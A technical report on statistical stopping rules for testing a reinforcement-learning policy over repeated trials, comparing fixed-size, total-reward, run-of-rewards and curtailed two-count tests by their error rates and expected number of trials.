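# Stopping rules for testing a learned policy: when to accept, reject or keep testing, and what it costs

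## The decision to be made, and the two ways to get it wrong

A stopping rule is an instruction, set before a test begins, for when to end the test and what verdict to give. Anyone who tests a learned behaviour through repeated runs needs one, because the results vary by chance and every run takes time or money. Suppose an engineer has trained a robot to load dishes into a rack and wants it to succeed about 90% of the time. The robot has succeeded in 18 of its first 20 attempts, which is exactly 90%, and the engineer must decide whether to stop testing.

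On that evidence alone, it should not. A robot with a true success rate of 80% would score 18 or better in about 21% of such tests, while one with a true rate of 90% would score below 18 in about 32% of them. For a score of 18, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 70% to 97%. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark that runs robots on real hardware, reports that tests in its field most often use 10 to 20 runs. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, gives a margin of error for a success rate near 90% of about 19 percentage points either way after 10 runs and about 6 after 100. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, quotes one robotics team's warning that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise due to insufficient statistical power".

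### Policies, trials and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns from rewards and punishments. A *policy* is what the system has learned to do in each situation it meets. A *trial* is one complete run of the policy, and it ends in either a *reward* or a *punishment*. This outcome can depend on many measurements. In the aviation example in *Leveraging Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Effective Policy Adoption and Validation* (Kuang and Leung, 2019), the tester combines the indicators logged during each trial into a score, which determines whether the trial is a pass or a failure. The probability that a trial ends in a reward is p, and the probability that it ends in a punishment is q = 1 − p.

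Kuang and Leung assume that trials are independent and identically distributed, an assumption behind most of the mathematics of stopping rules. Independence means that the result of one trial does not change the probabilities in any other, and identical distribution means that p is the same in every trial. Together they imply that only the counts of rewards and punishments, not their order, carry information about p. The tester must therefore keep the policy and the conditions fixed, since p changes if the policy keeps learning between trials. Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, a guide for planners of US military tests, restricts the method to a task that the system repeats under the same conditions. Real trials can break these assumptions, for example when one operator sets up every run.

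Stopping a test differs from stopping training. A tester wants to know how good a finished policy is, while a trainer wants to know whether more learning would improve the policy's behaviour. *Performance Dynamics and Termination Errors in Reinforcement Learning* (Kuang and Leung, 2019) notes that classical reinforcement learning algorithms stop when they reach an optimal policy.

A large body of theory also covers optimal stopping within a task. Thomas Ferguson's textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* gives the example of a house seller who receives one offer a day, pays a fixed cost for each day of waiting, and must choose when to accept. The seller knows how offers are distributed and earns money by stopping at the right one. A policy might face this problem within a trial, but the tester records only whether the trial ended in a reward. Stopping within a task and stopping a test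 share their mathematics. Ferguson traces optimal stopping back to the statistical testing problem, in which each observation has a cost and a wrong verdict brings a loss.

### Stopping rules and their errors

Ferguson's formal definition of a stopping rule requires that the decision to stop after trial n depend only on the first n results. A test also needs a verdict, accept or reject, for every way it can stop. The simplest rules fix the number of trials in advance, such as "Run 20 trials and accept if at least 18 end in rewards." Under other rules the number of trials, N, is random, and the definition even allows a test that never ends. Testers prevent this by setting a *cap*, the largest number of trials they are willing to run.

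To evaluate a rule, the tester chooses two success rates: p1, at which the policy should pass, and p0, a lower rate at which it should fail. *Wrong acceptance* means accepting a policy whose success rate is p0, and it has probability α. *Wrong rejection* means rejecting a policy whose success rate is p1, and it has probability β. Wrong acceptance usually harms users, who are left with an unreliable robot, while wrong rejection usually harms the developer, who throws away good work or pays for more training.

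Industrial handbooks may use α and β the opposite way from this report. In *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, α is the producer's risk, the chance that a good batch fails, and β is the consumer's risk. Truett points out that the letters swap depending on whether the tester starts by presuming the system good or bad.

With only 20 trials, the tester can move the pass mark but cannot make both errors small. The binomial distribution gives these figures for p0 = 0.80 and p1 = 0.90:

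| Rewards needed out of 20 | Wrong acceptance | Wrong rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 63% | 4% |
| 17 | 41% | 13% |
| 18 | 21% | 32% |
| 19 | 7% | 61% |
| 20 | 1% | 88% |

Letting the results decide when to stop does not remove the errors either, and a rule that gives up too readily can make one of them common. Kuang and Leung's *Performance Dynamics* analyses an unwritten rule that many people follow, giving up as soon as punishments equal or outnumber rewards. Suppose that the full run of trials would contain k rewards for every punishment, shuffled into random order. The probability of giving up before the end is then 2/(k + 1). Half of it comes from sequences that start with a punishment, which happens with probability 1/(k + 1). The other half comes from sequences that start with a reward and later fall back to a tie. The two kinds are equally common because swapping rewards and punishments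 up to the first tie turns each sequence of one kind into a sequence of the other. For a policy with nine rewards to every punishment, a success rate of 90%, the formula gives 20%, so the tester would discard one such policy in five. Simulations in the paper gave almost exactly the same figure.

Two further quantities describe a rule at success rates other than p0 and p1. The *acceptance curve*, which statisticians call the operating characteristic, is the probability that the rule accepts the policy, as a function of p. It equals α at p0 and 1 − β at p1. The *expected number of trials*, E[N], is the average length of the test at a given p. If each trial costs the same, the average cost of a test is E[N] times the cost per trial.

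### Why the two success rates need a gap

No finite test can reliably accept every policy with a success rate above a single number, say 90%, and reject every policy below it. The acceptance curve of a test with a cap is continuous, so it cannot jump from a low value to a high one at a single point. If p0 and p1 are the same number, the rule has only one probability of acceptance there. That probability equals both α and 1 − β, so the two error probabilities must add up to 1, and setting one to 5% makes the other 95%.

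Truett works through an example in which a test planner ignores this. The requirement is a 90% success rate, the budget is 50 trials, and the planner allows at most a 10% chance of passing a system whose true success rate is exactly 90%. To stay within that limit, the planner must reject any system that fails more than once. A supplier whose system has a true success rate of 95%, and so half the permitted failure rate, would then pass only 28% of the time.

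The remedy is to leave a range between p0 and p1 in which the tester does not guarantee a correct verdict. *Statistical Model Checking* (2010), a survey of methods for testing whether a computer system meets a probabilistic requirement, calls this range the indifference region. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses with Confidence Limits* (2010) credits the idea to the statistician Abraham Wald and adds that the region should be narrow enough that a wrong verdict inside it does little practical harm. The same difficulty arises when picking the best of several alternatives if there is a tie, and *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) attributes the corresponding remedy to work by Bechhofer in 1954.

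A narrower gap takes many more trials to detect, though, because the number of trials grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. With both errors at 10%, Truett's fixed-size test needs 86 trials to separate 90% from 80%, and 288 to separate 90% from 85%.

### A running example and a yardstick

This report uses the same example throughout. The tester wants to accept a policy that succeeds 90% of the time (p1 = 0.90) and reject one that succeeds 80% of the time (p0 = 0.80), with at most a 10% chance of accepting the worse policy (α = 0.10) and a 5% chance of rejecting the better one (β = 0.05). How many trials does this take if the tester fixes the number in advance?

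A normal approximation gives a quick answer. In n trials the number of rewards has mean np and standard deviation √(npq), which is 0.4√n at p0 and 0.3√n at p1. For a wrong acceptance probability of 10%, the pass mark must lie 1.282 standard deviations above the mean of the worse policy. For a wrong rejection probability of 5%, it must lie 1.645 standard deviations below the mean of the better one. Both conditions hold when

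0.8n + 1.282 × 0.4√n = 0.9n − 1.645 × 0.3√n.

This simplifies to 0.1n = 1.006√n, so √n is about 10.06 and n about 101. NIST's *Sample sizes required* works the same problem for a production line that runs at 10% defective, where the manager wants to detect a rise to 20%. NIST rounds up to 102 trials, then raises that to 112 with a standard correction for counts being whole numbers.

The exact answer lies between those two. Let c be the largest number of punishments with which the policy still passes. For each c, the tester finds the smallest n at which a policy with q = 0.2 has at most a 10% chance of c or fewer punishments, and then checks how often a policy with q = 0.1 would exceed c. With c = 15 the test needs 104 trials, but it wrongly rejects the good policy 5.4% of the time, just over the limit. With c = 16 it needs 109 trials and meets both limits. The smallest exact design is therefore:

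**Run 109 trials. Accept the policy if at least 93 end in rewards, and otherwise reject it.**

Its wrong acceptance probability is 9.9% and its wrong rejection probability is 4.3%. A policy with a success rate of 75% passes less than 1% of the time, and one with a success rate of 95% almost always passes. At 85%, in the middle of the gap, a policy passes 53% of the time.

This 109-trial test is the baseline for the other rules. If each trial takes ten minutes on a real robot, the test takes about 18 hours. E[N] is 109 at every value of p, so the test is the same length however well the policy performs. A policy that failed its first 30 trials would still go through the remaining 79.

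### Origins

This sort of waste prompted the modern theory. During the Second World War, the economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis worked at the Statistical Research Group, a team at Columbia University that solved problems for the US military, including how to compare two designs of naval projectile. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* reprints Friedman's recollection that the textbook answer was to fix a number of paired firings, say 1,000, and declare a design superior if it won more than 53% of them. A Navy captain objected that an experienced ordnance officer would often see the answer after a few hundred rounds.

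Wallis and Friedman suspected that a test designed for early stopping could more than make up for being slightly less efficient when run to full length. They could not work out the theory, so they took the problem to their colleague Wald. Wallis recalled, in an account quoted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis* (2020), that Wald was unenthusiastic at the first meeting. The next day Wald telephoned to say that such tests might exist but would probably be less powerful than existing ones. A day later he called again to say that they did exist and were more powerful, and that he could explain how to make them. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, published the theory, including the sequential probability ratio test, which measures the evidence for p1 against p0 after every trial. George Barnard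 led similar work in Britain, and Alan Turing developed a related method for breaking German ciphers.

Much later, Kuang, Leung and Sung (2019) took up the question for reinforcement learning in *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning*. They treated a learning episode as a sequence of random rewards and punishments, each with a cost, and looked for rules that reach the right conclusion at low cost. They observed that wrongly concluding success and wrongly concluding failure are both unavoidable, as in ordinary statistical testing. Kuang and Leung then separated the trials before a policy's adoption from the monitoring after it. For the trials, they proposed two simple counting rules: stop when m rewards have arrived in total or, where failure would be dangerous, only when m have arrived in a row.

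## Stopping after a set number of rewards, in total or in a row

A tester can apply either of Kuang and Leung's counting rules without statistics. The *total-rewards rule* stops the test after m rewards in total, and the *consecutive-rewards rule* stops it after m rewards in a row, so every punishment resets its count to zero. The tester chooses m in advance, but the length of the test depends on chance. On the same sequence of trials, the consecutive-rewards rule never stops before the total-rewards rule, because m rewards in a row are also m rewards in total. How much later it stops depends heavily on m and p.

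### Waiting for m rewards in total

Let Y be the number of trials up to and including the first reward. The first trial always takes place, and with probability q it ends in a punishment and the wait starts again. The mean is therefore E[Y] = 1 + qE[Y], which gives E[Y] = 1/p. The same argument for Y² gives E[Y²] = 1 + 2qE[Y] + qE[Y²], so E[Y²] = (1 + q)/p². Subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of q/p².

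After each reward, the wait for the next one starts from nothing, and trials are independent. The length of the test, N, is therefore the sum of m independent waits, each distributed like Y. Means add, and so do the variances of independent quantities:

E[N] = m/p and Var[N] = mq/p².

The fixed-size test in the running example passes a policy with 93 rewards out of 109 trials. If the tester instead continues until the policy has earned 93 rewards, a policy with p = 0.90 takes 103 trials on average (standard deviation 3.4), and one with p = 0.80 takes 116 (standard deviation 5.4). At ten minutes a trial, the worse policy takes about two hours longer to test.

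Budgeting requires the whole distribution as well as its mean. The m-th reward arrives after exactly k punishments if trial m + k is a reward and the k punishments fall anywhere among the m + k − 1 trials before it. Feller (1957), in *An Introduction to Probability Theory and Its Applications*, a standard textbook, gives the resulting probability:

P(k punishments before the m-th reward) = C(m + k − 1, k) p^m q^k,

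where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the negative binomial distribution. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Negative binomial distribution*, the name comes from a binomial with a negative exponent: the probabilities are the coefficients in the expansion of p^m (1 − qz)^(−m) in powers of z.

Feller also writes the formula as C(−m, k) p^m (−q)^k, using binomial coefficients extended to negative numbers. Kuang and colleagues print this version without the minus sign in front of m. As printed, their formula gives a probability of −0.24, instead of 0.24, for exactly one punishment before the 20th reward when p = 0.9. The exact figures in their table follow from the correct formula, so the error did not affect their results.

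### Waiting for m rewards in a row

The waiting time for a run of successes is an old problem. Koutras, in a paper on success runs, attributes it to Abraham De Moivre. The simplest way to find the mean waiting time is to cut the sequence of trials after each punishment, so that each piece is one attempt at a run. With m = 3, for example, a test might go reward, reward, punishment; punishment; reward, reward, reward. This test has two failed attempts and one successful attempt, in seven trials.

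An attempt succeeds with probability p^m. Its first trial always takes place, its second takes place only if the first was a reward, its third only if the first two were, and so on up to the m-th. The expected length of an attempt is therefore

1 + p + p² + … + p^(m−1) = (1 − p^m)/q.

If the attempt fails, which happens with probability 1 − p^m, the tester is back at the start. So E[N] = (1 − p^m)/q + (1 − p^m)E[N], and solving for E[N] gives

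E[N] = (1 − p^m)/(q p^m).

When p = 0.9 and m = 10, an attempt lasts 6.5 trials on average and succeeds 35% of the time, so the tester needs an average of about 2.9 attempts, or 18.7 trials. When p = 0.6, an attempt lasts 2.5 trials on average but succeeds only 0.6% of the time, so the average test takes 411 trials.

The mean grows exponentially with m. A tester who has just seen m − 1 rewards in a row needs one more trial, and with probability q that trial sends the count back to zero. Writing E_m for the mean wait for a run of m, this gives E_m = (E_(m−1) + 1)/p, so each extra reward in the required run multiplies the wait by a little more than 1/p. Under the total-rewards rule, each extra reward only adds 1/p. The formulas give these expected numbers of trials for the two success rates in the running example:

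| m | In total, p = 0.90 | In total, p = 0.80 | In a row, p = 0.90 | In a row, p = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 11.1 | 12.5 | 18.7 | 41.6 |
| 20 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 72.3 | 429 |
| 30 | 33.3 | 37.5 | 226 | 4,034 |

The worse policy takes 12.5% longer under the total-rewards rule, whatever the value of m. Under the consecutive-rewards rule, it takes more than twice as long at m = 10 and about 18 times as long at m = 30. The wait for a run is therefore much more sensitive to p, but it can also be very long. At ten minutes a trial, a run of 30 takes the better policy about 38 hours and the worse one four weeks.

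The same cut yields the whole distribution through a generating function, which is a power series A(z) whose coefficient of z^n is the probability that the test ends at trial n. A successful first attempt contributes p^m z^m. A first attempt that fails after j rewards contributes qz(pz)^j, and the rest of the test then contributes another factor A(z). Adding the cases and solving gives

A(z) = p^m z^m / (1 − qz[1 + pz + … + (pz)^(m−1)]).

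This agrees with Feller's generating function, which he derived in a different way, from the probability that a run ends at a given trial whether or not it is the first. The derivative of A at z = 1 is the mean, and the second derivative leads to the variance:

Var[N] = 1/(q p^m)² − (2m + 1)/(q p^m) − p/q².

Kuang and Leung use Feller's method and get the same mean and variance, but their printed generating function has q^m where it should have qz. At z = 1 the function is the sum of the probabilities, so it should equal 1, but the printed version gives about 0.25 when m = 3 and p = 0.6.

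Mane (2023), in *Factorial Moments of the Geometric Distribution of Order k*, confirms both formulas without differentiation. Mane proves that the mean equals the probability that the first run ends at exactly trial 2m + 1, divided by (q p^m)². For the run to end there, the first m trials must not all be rewards, trial m + 1 must be a punishment, and the next m trials must all be rewards, so this probability is q p^m (1 − p^m). Dividing by (q p^m)² gives the mean found above. The variance follows similarly from the probability that the first run ends at trial 3m + 2.

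### The simulations

Kuang and Leung tested the formulas by simulating 100,000 complete tests, which they call episodes, at each of twelve combinations of m and p. A selection of the average test lengths follows:

| m | p | In a row, formula | In a row, simulated | In total, formula | In total, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 9.07 | 9.05 | 5.00 | 4.99 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 29.65 | 29.77 | 8.33 | 8.35 |
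| 5 | 0.90 | 6.94 | 6.93 | 5.56 | 5.56 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 410.95 | 412.69 | 16.67 | 16.67 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 67.03 | 67.05 | 13.33 | 13.33 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 18.68 | 18.67 | 11.11 | 11.11 |

At p = 0.6 and m = 10, getting ten rewards in a row takes about 411 trials on average, while getting ten in total takes 16.7. The simulated average for ten in a row is 1.7 trials above the formula's value. This difference is consistent with chance, because with a standard deviation of 403 trials, the average of 100,000 tests has a standard error of about 1.3. Every simulated mean for the consecutive-rewards rule lies within two standard errors of the formula. The simulations draw independent trials with a constant p, so they check the algebra but cannot show whether real trials meet those conditions.

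The row for m = 10 and p = 0.9 contains a mistake. Its standard deviations are 7.01 for a run and 1.83 for a total, which are the values for m = 3 and p = 0.6 at the top of the table. The variance formulas give

√130.3 ≈ 11.4 for ten in a row, and √1.235 ≈ 1.11 for ten in total.

A tester who relied on the printed figures would understate the spread of the consecutive-rewards rule by almost 40% and overstate that of the total-rewards rule by about 65%. The simulated standard deviations in that row are also copies, so the table can't be used to check the spread at that setting. At the other eleven settings, the simulated and calculated standard deviations agree to within 1%.

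The spread matters because the wait for a long run is so variable. At p = 0.6 and m = 10 its standard deviation is almost as large as its mean. Feller gives an approximation for the probability that no run has appeared after n trials:

P(N > n) ≈ (1 − px)/((m + 1 − mx)q) × x^(−(n+1)),

where x is the positive root of x = 1 + q p^m x^(m+1) other than 1/p. For two heads in a row with a fair coin, the error is 0.016 after two tosses and 0.0005 after five. For ten rewards in a row at p = 0.6, x is about 1.0025, and the approximation puts the median test at 287 trials, well below the mean of 411. About one test in twenty takes more than 1,200.

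Averages over a few such tests are also unreliable. Kuang and Leung plot the running average for m = 5 and p = 0.6. It fluctuates noticeably for the first 200 simulated tests and settles only after about 400. Even then, the standard error is 1.3 trials on a mean of about 30. Few people testing a physical robot could repeat a whole test 400 times, so they must rely on the formulas to plan its length.

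### What a reward costs, and the risk of overspending

To compare rules with different values of m, Kuang and Leung divide the expected number of trials by the number of rewards required. This *cost ratio* is the average number of trials the tester pays for per required reward. For the total-rewards rule it is

r₂ = 1/p,

and for the consecutive-rewards rule it is

r₁ = (1 − p^m)/(m q p^m).

At p = 0.6 and m = 10, the total-rewards rule takes 1.67 trials per required reward on average, and the consecutive-rewards rule takes 41. The same formulas, with p and q exchanged, give the expected wait for punishments when monitoring an adopted policy.

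The expected cost is a poor guide to the chance of a large overrun, so Kuang and colleagues calculate the probability that the total-rewards rule exceeds a budget. The rule always requires m rewards, so the budget covers only the punishments that arrive before the m-th reward. The number of punishments has mean mq/p and variance mq/p². If the budget allows b punishments, the probability of exceeding it is 1 minus the sum of the negative binomial probabilities of k punishments, from k = 0 to b.

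They call this sum laborious and suggest replacing it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. The approximate chance of exceeding the budget is then 1 − Φ((bp − mq)/√(mq)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Their table compares the two calculations for 24 combinations of m, p and b, including these:

| Rewards required | p | Mean punishments | Budget b | Exact chance of exceeding b | Normal approximation |
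|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 20.0 | 30 | 0.059 | 0.057 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 7 | 0.156 | 0.212 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2 | 0.380 | 0.556 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 7 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 8 | 0.121 | 0.163 |

The approximation works well when the policy produces many punishments and badly when it produces few. In the third row, the budget of 2 is just below the mean of 2.2. A normal distribution is symmetric, so it puts more than half of its probability above 2. The true distribution has a long right tail that pulls the mean up, and only 38% of tests exceed the budget. Part of the error arises because punishments come in whole numbers. The usual correction, using 2.5 in place of 2, lowers the estimate from 0.556 to 0.430, which is still too high.

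Kuang and colleagues find the approximation acceptable in most cases because its absolute error is usually below 0.1. The error exceeds that in only two of their 24 rows, both with m = 20 and p = 0.9. But when the budget is generous, a small absolute error can be a large relative one. With b = 7, the exact probability of an overrun is 0.0039 and the approximate one is 0.0012, so the approximation is off by less than 0.003 but understates the risk by a factor of about three. This kind of error is the most likely to matter in practice, because good policies produce few punishments and careful testers set budgets they will rarely exceed. A spreadsheet can now calculate the exact sum at once.

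The table also has two errors in its budgets. Some budgets are set at 1.2 times the mean, rounded to the nearest whole number. For m = 20 and p = 0.9 this gives 2.67, which rounds to 3, but the table uses 2. With b = 3 the exact chance is 0.193 and the approximation is 0.310, so the approximation is still poor. For m = 50 and p = 0.5 the table lists a budget of 50, but the probabilities beside it are for the correct budget of 60.

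The normal approximation is more accurate in the running example, which requires more rewards. With m = 93, a policy with p = 0.90 receives more than the allowed 16 punishments 4.3% of the time, and the normal formula gives 4.7%.

### Every policy passes eventually

Both rules are flawed as acceptance tests because, unless the tester caps the number of trials, every policy with a success rate above zero will eventually produce the required rewards. Feller proves this for the total-rewards rule by adding the negative binomial probabilities over all k, which gives p^m (1 − q)^(−m) = 1. For the consecutive-rewards rule, each separate block of m trials consists entirely of rewards with probability p^m, so the chance that this happens in none of the first j blocks is (1 − p^m)^j, which shrinks to zero as j grows.

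If reaching m rewards means acceptance, every policy with p above 0 is eventually accepted, so the acceptance curve is flat at 1 over that range. The probability of wrong rejection is 0 and that of wrong acceptance is 1. Raising m only makes the test longer. Even if the rewards must be consecutive, a policy that fails one trial in five will eventually get ten in a row, after 42 trials on average.

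When trials are slow, a tester may lose patience and stop before a bad policy produces the required run of successes. This is much less likely in a simulator. Feller calculates mean waits for runs at one trial per second. A fair coin, like a policy that fails half the time, takes an average of 34 minutes to produce ten heads in a row and 24 days to produce 20. At a thousand simulated trials per second, the run of 20 would take about 35 minutes.

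Kuang and Leung propose adopting the policy if the cost ratio is below a threshold set by the tester, h₁ for the consecutive-rewards rule or h₂ for the total-rewards rule. But r₁ and r₂ are expected values that depend on p, which the tester does not know. The condition 1/p < h₂ is equivalent to p > 1/h₂, so a tester who could check it directly would not need a test.

Another problem with the consecutive-rewards ratio is that it depends on m as well as p. A policy with p = 0.90 has a ratio of 1.4 at m = 5 and 3.6 at m = 20, while one with p = 0.80 has a ratio of 2.1 at m = 5. A tester who accepts policies with ratios below 3 would therefore accept the worse policy at m = 5 and reject the better one at m = 20, even knowing both ratios exactly.

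The proposal becomes usable if the tester replaces the expected ratio with the observed one, N/m, the number of trials run per required reward. Kuang and colleagues had already based their verdict on an observable quantity of this kind, the number of punishments per reward at the end of the test (N/m − 1). They suggest limits such as 30%, 50% or 70%, which correspond to success rates of about 77%, 67% and 59%. These are too low for the running example. With m = 93 and a limit of 30%, a policy with p = 0.80 would pass almost four times in five.

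With a suitable threshold, the observed ratio does separate good policies from bad. Suppose the tester waits for 93 rewards and accepts if they took no more than 109 trials, or at most 1.172 trials per reward. The 93rd reward arrives by trial 109 exactly when the first 109 trials contain at least 93 rewards. Random Services, an online probability text, describes this relation by calling the binomial and negative binomial sequences inverse to each other. The rule therefore has the same error probabilities as the fixed-size test, 9.9% for wrong acceptance and 4.3% for wrong rejection.

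The threshold achieves this only if m is large enough. If the tester keeps the ratio of 1.172 but requires only ten rewards, the policy must reach them within 11 trials, and wrong acceptance rises to 32% and wrong rejection to 30%. The consecutive-rewards rule has lower error rates than that if the tester requires a run of 20 within 109 trials. Feller's approximation gives about 20% for wrong acceptance and 19% for wrong rejection, which are still much higher than the fixed-size test's rates.

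Judging by the observed ratio also changes when testing should stop. After the 17th punishment, a policy can no longer collect 93 rewards within 109 trials, so it is certain to fail. The original total-rewards rule would still continue the test until the 93rd reward. It makes more sense to stop at the 17th punishment and reject the policy, which requires a rule that can end the test on either rewards or punishments.

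## Counting rules that can also reject

Under the *two-count rule*, the tester accepts the policy at the m-th reward or rejects it at the d-th punishment, whichever comes first. In the running example, m is 93 and d is 17. The rule then gives the same verdicts as the 109-trial test, usually in fewer trials and never in more.

### Two targets

Suppose that the tester always ran m + d − 1 trials. They could not contain both m rewards and d punishments, because that would take m + d trials. Nor could they fall short of both targets, because m − 1 rewards and d − 1 punishments add up to only m + d − 2 trials. So the results reach exactly one target by trial m + d − 1, and once they have reached it, further trials cannot change the verdict. The acceptance curve is therefore that of a fixed-size test:

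P(accept) = P(at least m rewards in m + d − 1 trials).

Statisticians call this kind of early stopping *curtailment*. *Clinical Trial Design Using A Stopped Negative Binomial Distribution* (Deveaux, Kane and Zelterman, 2015) proves the same equality algebraically for small medical trials. In its example, a trial enrols up to 17 patients and declares a treatment superior if at least seven respond. The trial can stop at the seventh response or the eleventh non-response, so it needs between 7 and 17 patients, and about 14 on average if the true response rate is 20%.

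The test ends at trial k if that trial brings either the m-th reward or the d-th punishment, so its length has the distribution

P(N = k) = C(k − 1, m − 1) p^m q^(k−m) + C(k − 1, d − 1) q^d p^(k−d),

where each term applies only if k has reached the target in question. The mean follows from the identity k·C(k − 1, m − 1) = m·C(k, m). It turns k times the first term into m/p times the probability that reward number m + 1 arrives at trial k + 1. Adding over k = m to m + d − 1, and treating the punishments in the same way, gives

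E[N] = (m/p)·P(R ≥ m + 1) + (d/q)·P(R ≤ m − 1),

where R is the number of rewards in m + d trials.

With m = 93 and d = 17, a policy with p = 0.90 takes 102.8 trials on average and one with p = 0.80 takes 83.7. The saving is small for good policies, because they still need 93 rewards to be accepted, and it grows as policies get worse. A policy that succeeds half the time takes 34 trials on average. At ten minutes a trial, that is under six hours, compared with 18 hours for the full 109. A policy that fails every trial is rejected after 17.

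The tester can also see at any point how the test is likely to end, because, as Deveaux and colleagues point out, the rest of the test is another two-count test with smaller targets. For example, after 50 rewards and 10 punishments, the policy needs 43 more rewards before 7 more punishments to pass. From there, a policy with p = 0.90 would pass 79% of the time, and one with p = 0.80 would pass 12% of the time.

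The length of such a test doesn't always show its verdict, so a report should also give the verdict or the counts. For example, the 17-patient trial can stop after 11 patients either because seven responded or because none did.

Testers who run several robots or simulators at once cannot always stop on the exact trial that settles the result, so they run some extra trials, but this does not affect the error rates. *Exact sequential single-arm trial design with curtailment for binary endpoint* (2023) notes that if investigators skip some interim checks, the number of responders may overshoot the target, but the decision is the same. This also holds here as long as the total never exceeds 109 trials.

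*Curtailed and Uniformly Most Powerful Sequential Tests* (Eisenberg and Ghosh, 1980) describes how to construct curtailed tests and identifies a class that contains uniformly most powerful sequential tests. A test is uniformly most powerful if no other test with the same limit on wrong acceptance is more likely to accept a good policy, whatever that policy's success rate. Such a test does not necessarily need the fewest trials. *Randomized Sequential Tests* (1970) compared curtailed tests with the sequential probability ratio test at equal error probabilities and found the latter better if the tester may randomise.

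### Ratio limits and races

Two rules that Kuang and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning are special cases of the two-count rule. One is a limit on punishments per reward, applied after the m-th reward. If the limit is ρ, the policy fails when it has at least ρm punishments, so d is ρm rounded up to a whole number. With m = 93, any limit from just above 17.2% to 18.3% gives d = 17, as in the running example. A limit of 30% gives d = 28.

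Because their version waits for all m rewards, a policy with p = 0.5 takes 186 trials on average to collect 93. Stopping at the 17th punishment would reduce that to about 34. They say that a test should end earlier when "an inordinate number of negative rewards" has built up.

Their answer to it was the *first-to-h rule*, which sets both targets to the same number, h. They describe it as a game in which one player scores a point for every reward and the other for every punishment. It works like a series in sport, since the first side to win five games has also won a best-of-nine series. The probability that the policy passes is the probability of at least h rewards in 2h − 1 trials. Their table gives these values:

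| p | h = 3 | h = 5 | h = 11 | h = 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.683 | 0.733 | 0.826 | 0.904 |
| 0.7 | 0.837 | 0.901 | 0.974 | 0.996 |
| 0.8 | 0.942 | 0.980 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 0.9 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At p = 0.6, raising h from 5 to 21 increases the chance of passing from 73.3% to 90.4% and the expected length from 7.4 to 34.4 trials. By symmetry, a policy with p = 0.4 passes 27% of the time with h = 5 and 10% with h = 21.

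The acceptance curve passes through one half at p = 0.5 for every h. The rule therefore tests whether the policy succeeds more often than it fails, and a larger h only makes the test more reliable. This is useful when the standard is 50%, for example when each trial is a contest between two policies. It is useless in the running example, because a policy with p = 0.80 passes 98% of the time with h = 5 and almost always with h = 21. To move the curve's midpoint to about 85%, the targets must be unequal, such as 93 successes and 17 failures.

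### A run of rewards before the d-th punishment

The same fix works for the consecutive-rewards rule. Under the *run-before-d-punishments rule*, the tester accepts the policy after m rewards in a row and rejects it at the d-th punishment.

As before, cutting the sequence after each punishment divides it into separate attempts at a run. Each attempt succeeds with probability p^m, and each failed attempt contains one punishment. The policy fails the test only if d attempts in a row fail, so

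P(accept) = 1 − (1 − p^m)^d.

For the length, the tester always makes a first attempt, makes a second with probability 1 − p^m, a third with probability (1 − p^m)², and so on up to the d-th. These probabilities add up to [1 − (1 − p^m)^d]/p^m, the expected number of attempts. An attempt lasts (1 − p^m)/q trials on average, however many came before it. Multiplying the two gives

E[N] = [(1 − p^m)/q] · [1 − (1 − p^m)^d]/p^m.

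As d grows, the second factor tends to 1/p^m and the formula returns to that of the accept-only rule.

The tester now needs values of m and d that meet both error limits. A policy with p = 0.90 must fail at most 5% of the time, which sets a minimum for d:

d ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.9^m).

A policy with p = 0.80 must pass at most 10% of the time, which sets a maximum:

d ≤ ln 0.90 / ln(1 − 0.8^m).

With a short run, the minimum is above the maximum and no d will do. Lengthening the run brings them together, because each extra reward favours the better policy by another factor of 0.9/0.8. At m = 28 they almost meet, with a minimum of 55.7 and a maximum of 54.4. At m = 29, any d from 63 to 68 works, and the smallest gives the shortest test:

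**Accept the policy after 29 rewards in a row. Reject it at the 63rd punishment.**

Its wrong acceptance probability is 9.3% and its wrong rejection probability is 4.8%. These are close to the errors of the two-count rule, but the test is much longer for policies near the two success rates that matter:

| p | Two-count rule: accepts | Two-count rule: E[N] | Run rule: accepts | Run rule: E[N] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
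| 0.50 | 0% | 34 | 0% | 126 |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 84 | 9.3% | 300 |
| 0.85 | 53% | 100 | 43% | 319 |
| 0.90 | 95.7% | 103 | 95.2% | 193 |
| 0.95 | 100% | 98 | 100% | 69 |

At ten minutes a trial, the run rule takes about 32 hours for the better policy and 50 for the worse one, compared with 17 and 14 under the two-count rule. Its maximum number of trials is also much higher. A policy could get 28 rewards in a row and then fail, and repeat this 63 times, for a total of 1,827 trials.

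The expected test length rises and then falls as the success rate p increases. Very bad policies reach the failure limit quickly, very good ones soon produce a run of successes, and those in between take longer to do either. The same average length can therefore correspond to two different success rates. An average of 126 trials, for example, could come from a policy that succeeds half the time or from one that succeeds between 90% and 95% of the time. For this reason, Chan, Ng and Balakrishnan (2008), in *Statistical inference for start-up demonstration tests with rejection of units*, rule out the method of moments, which would estimate p by matching the observed average length to its formula.

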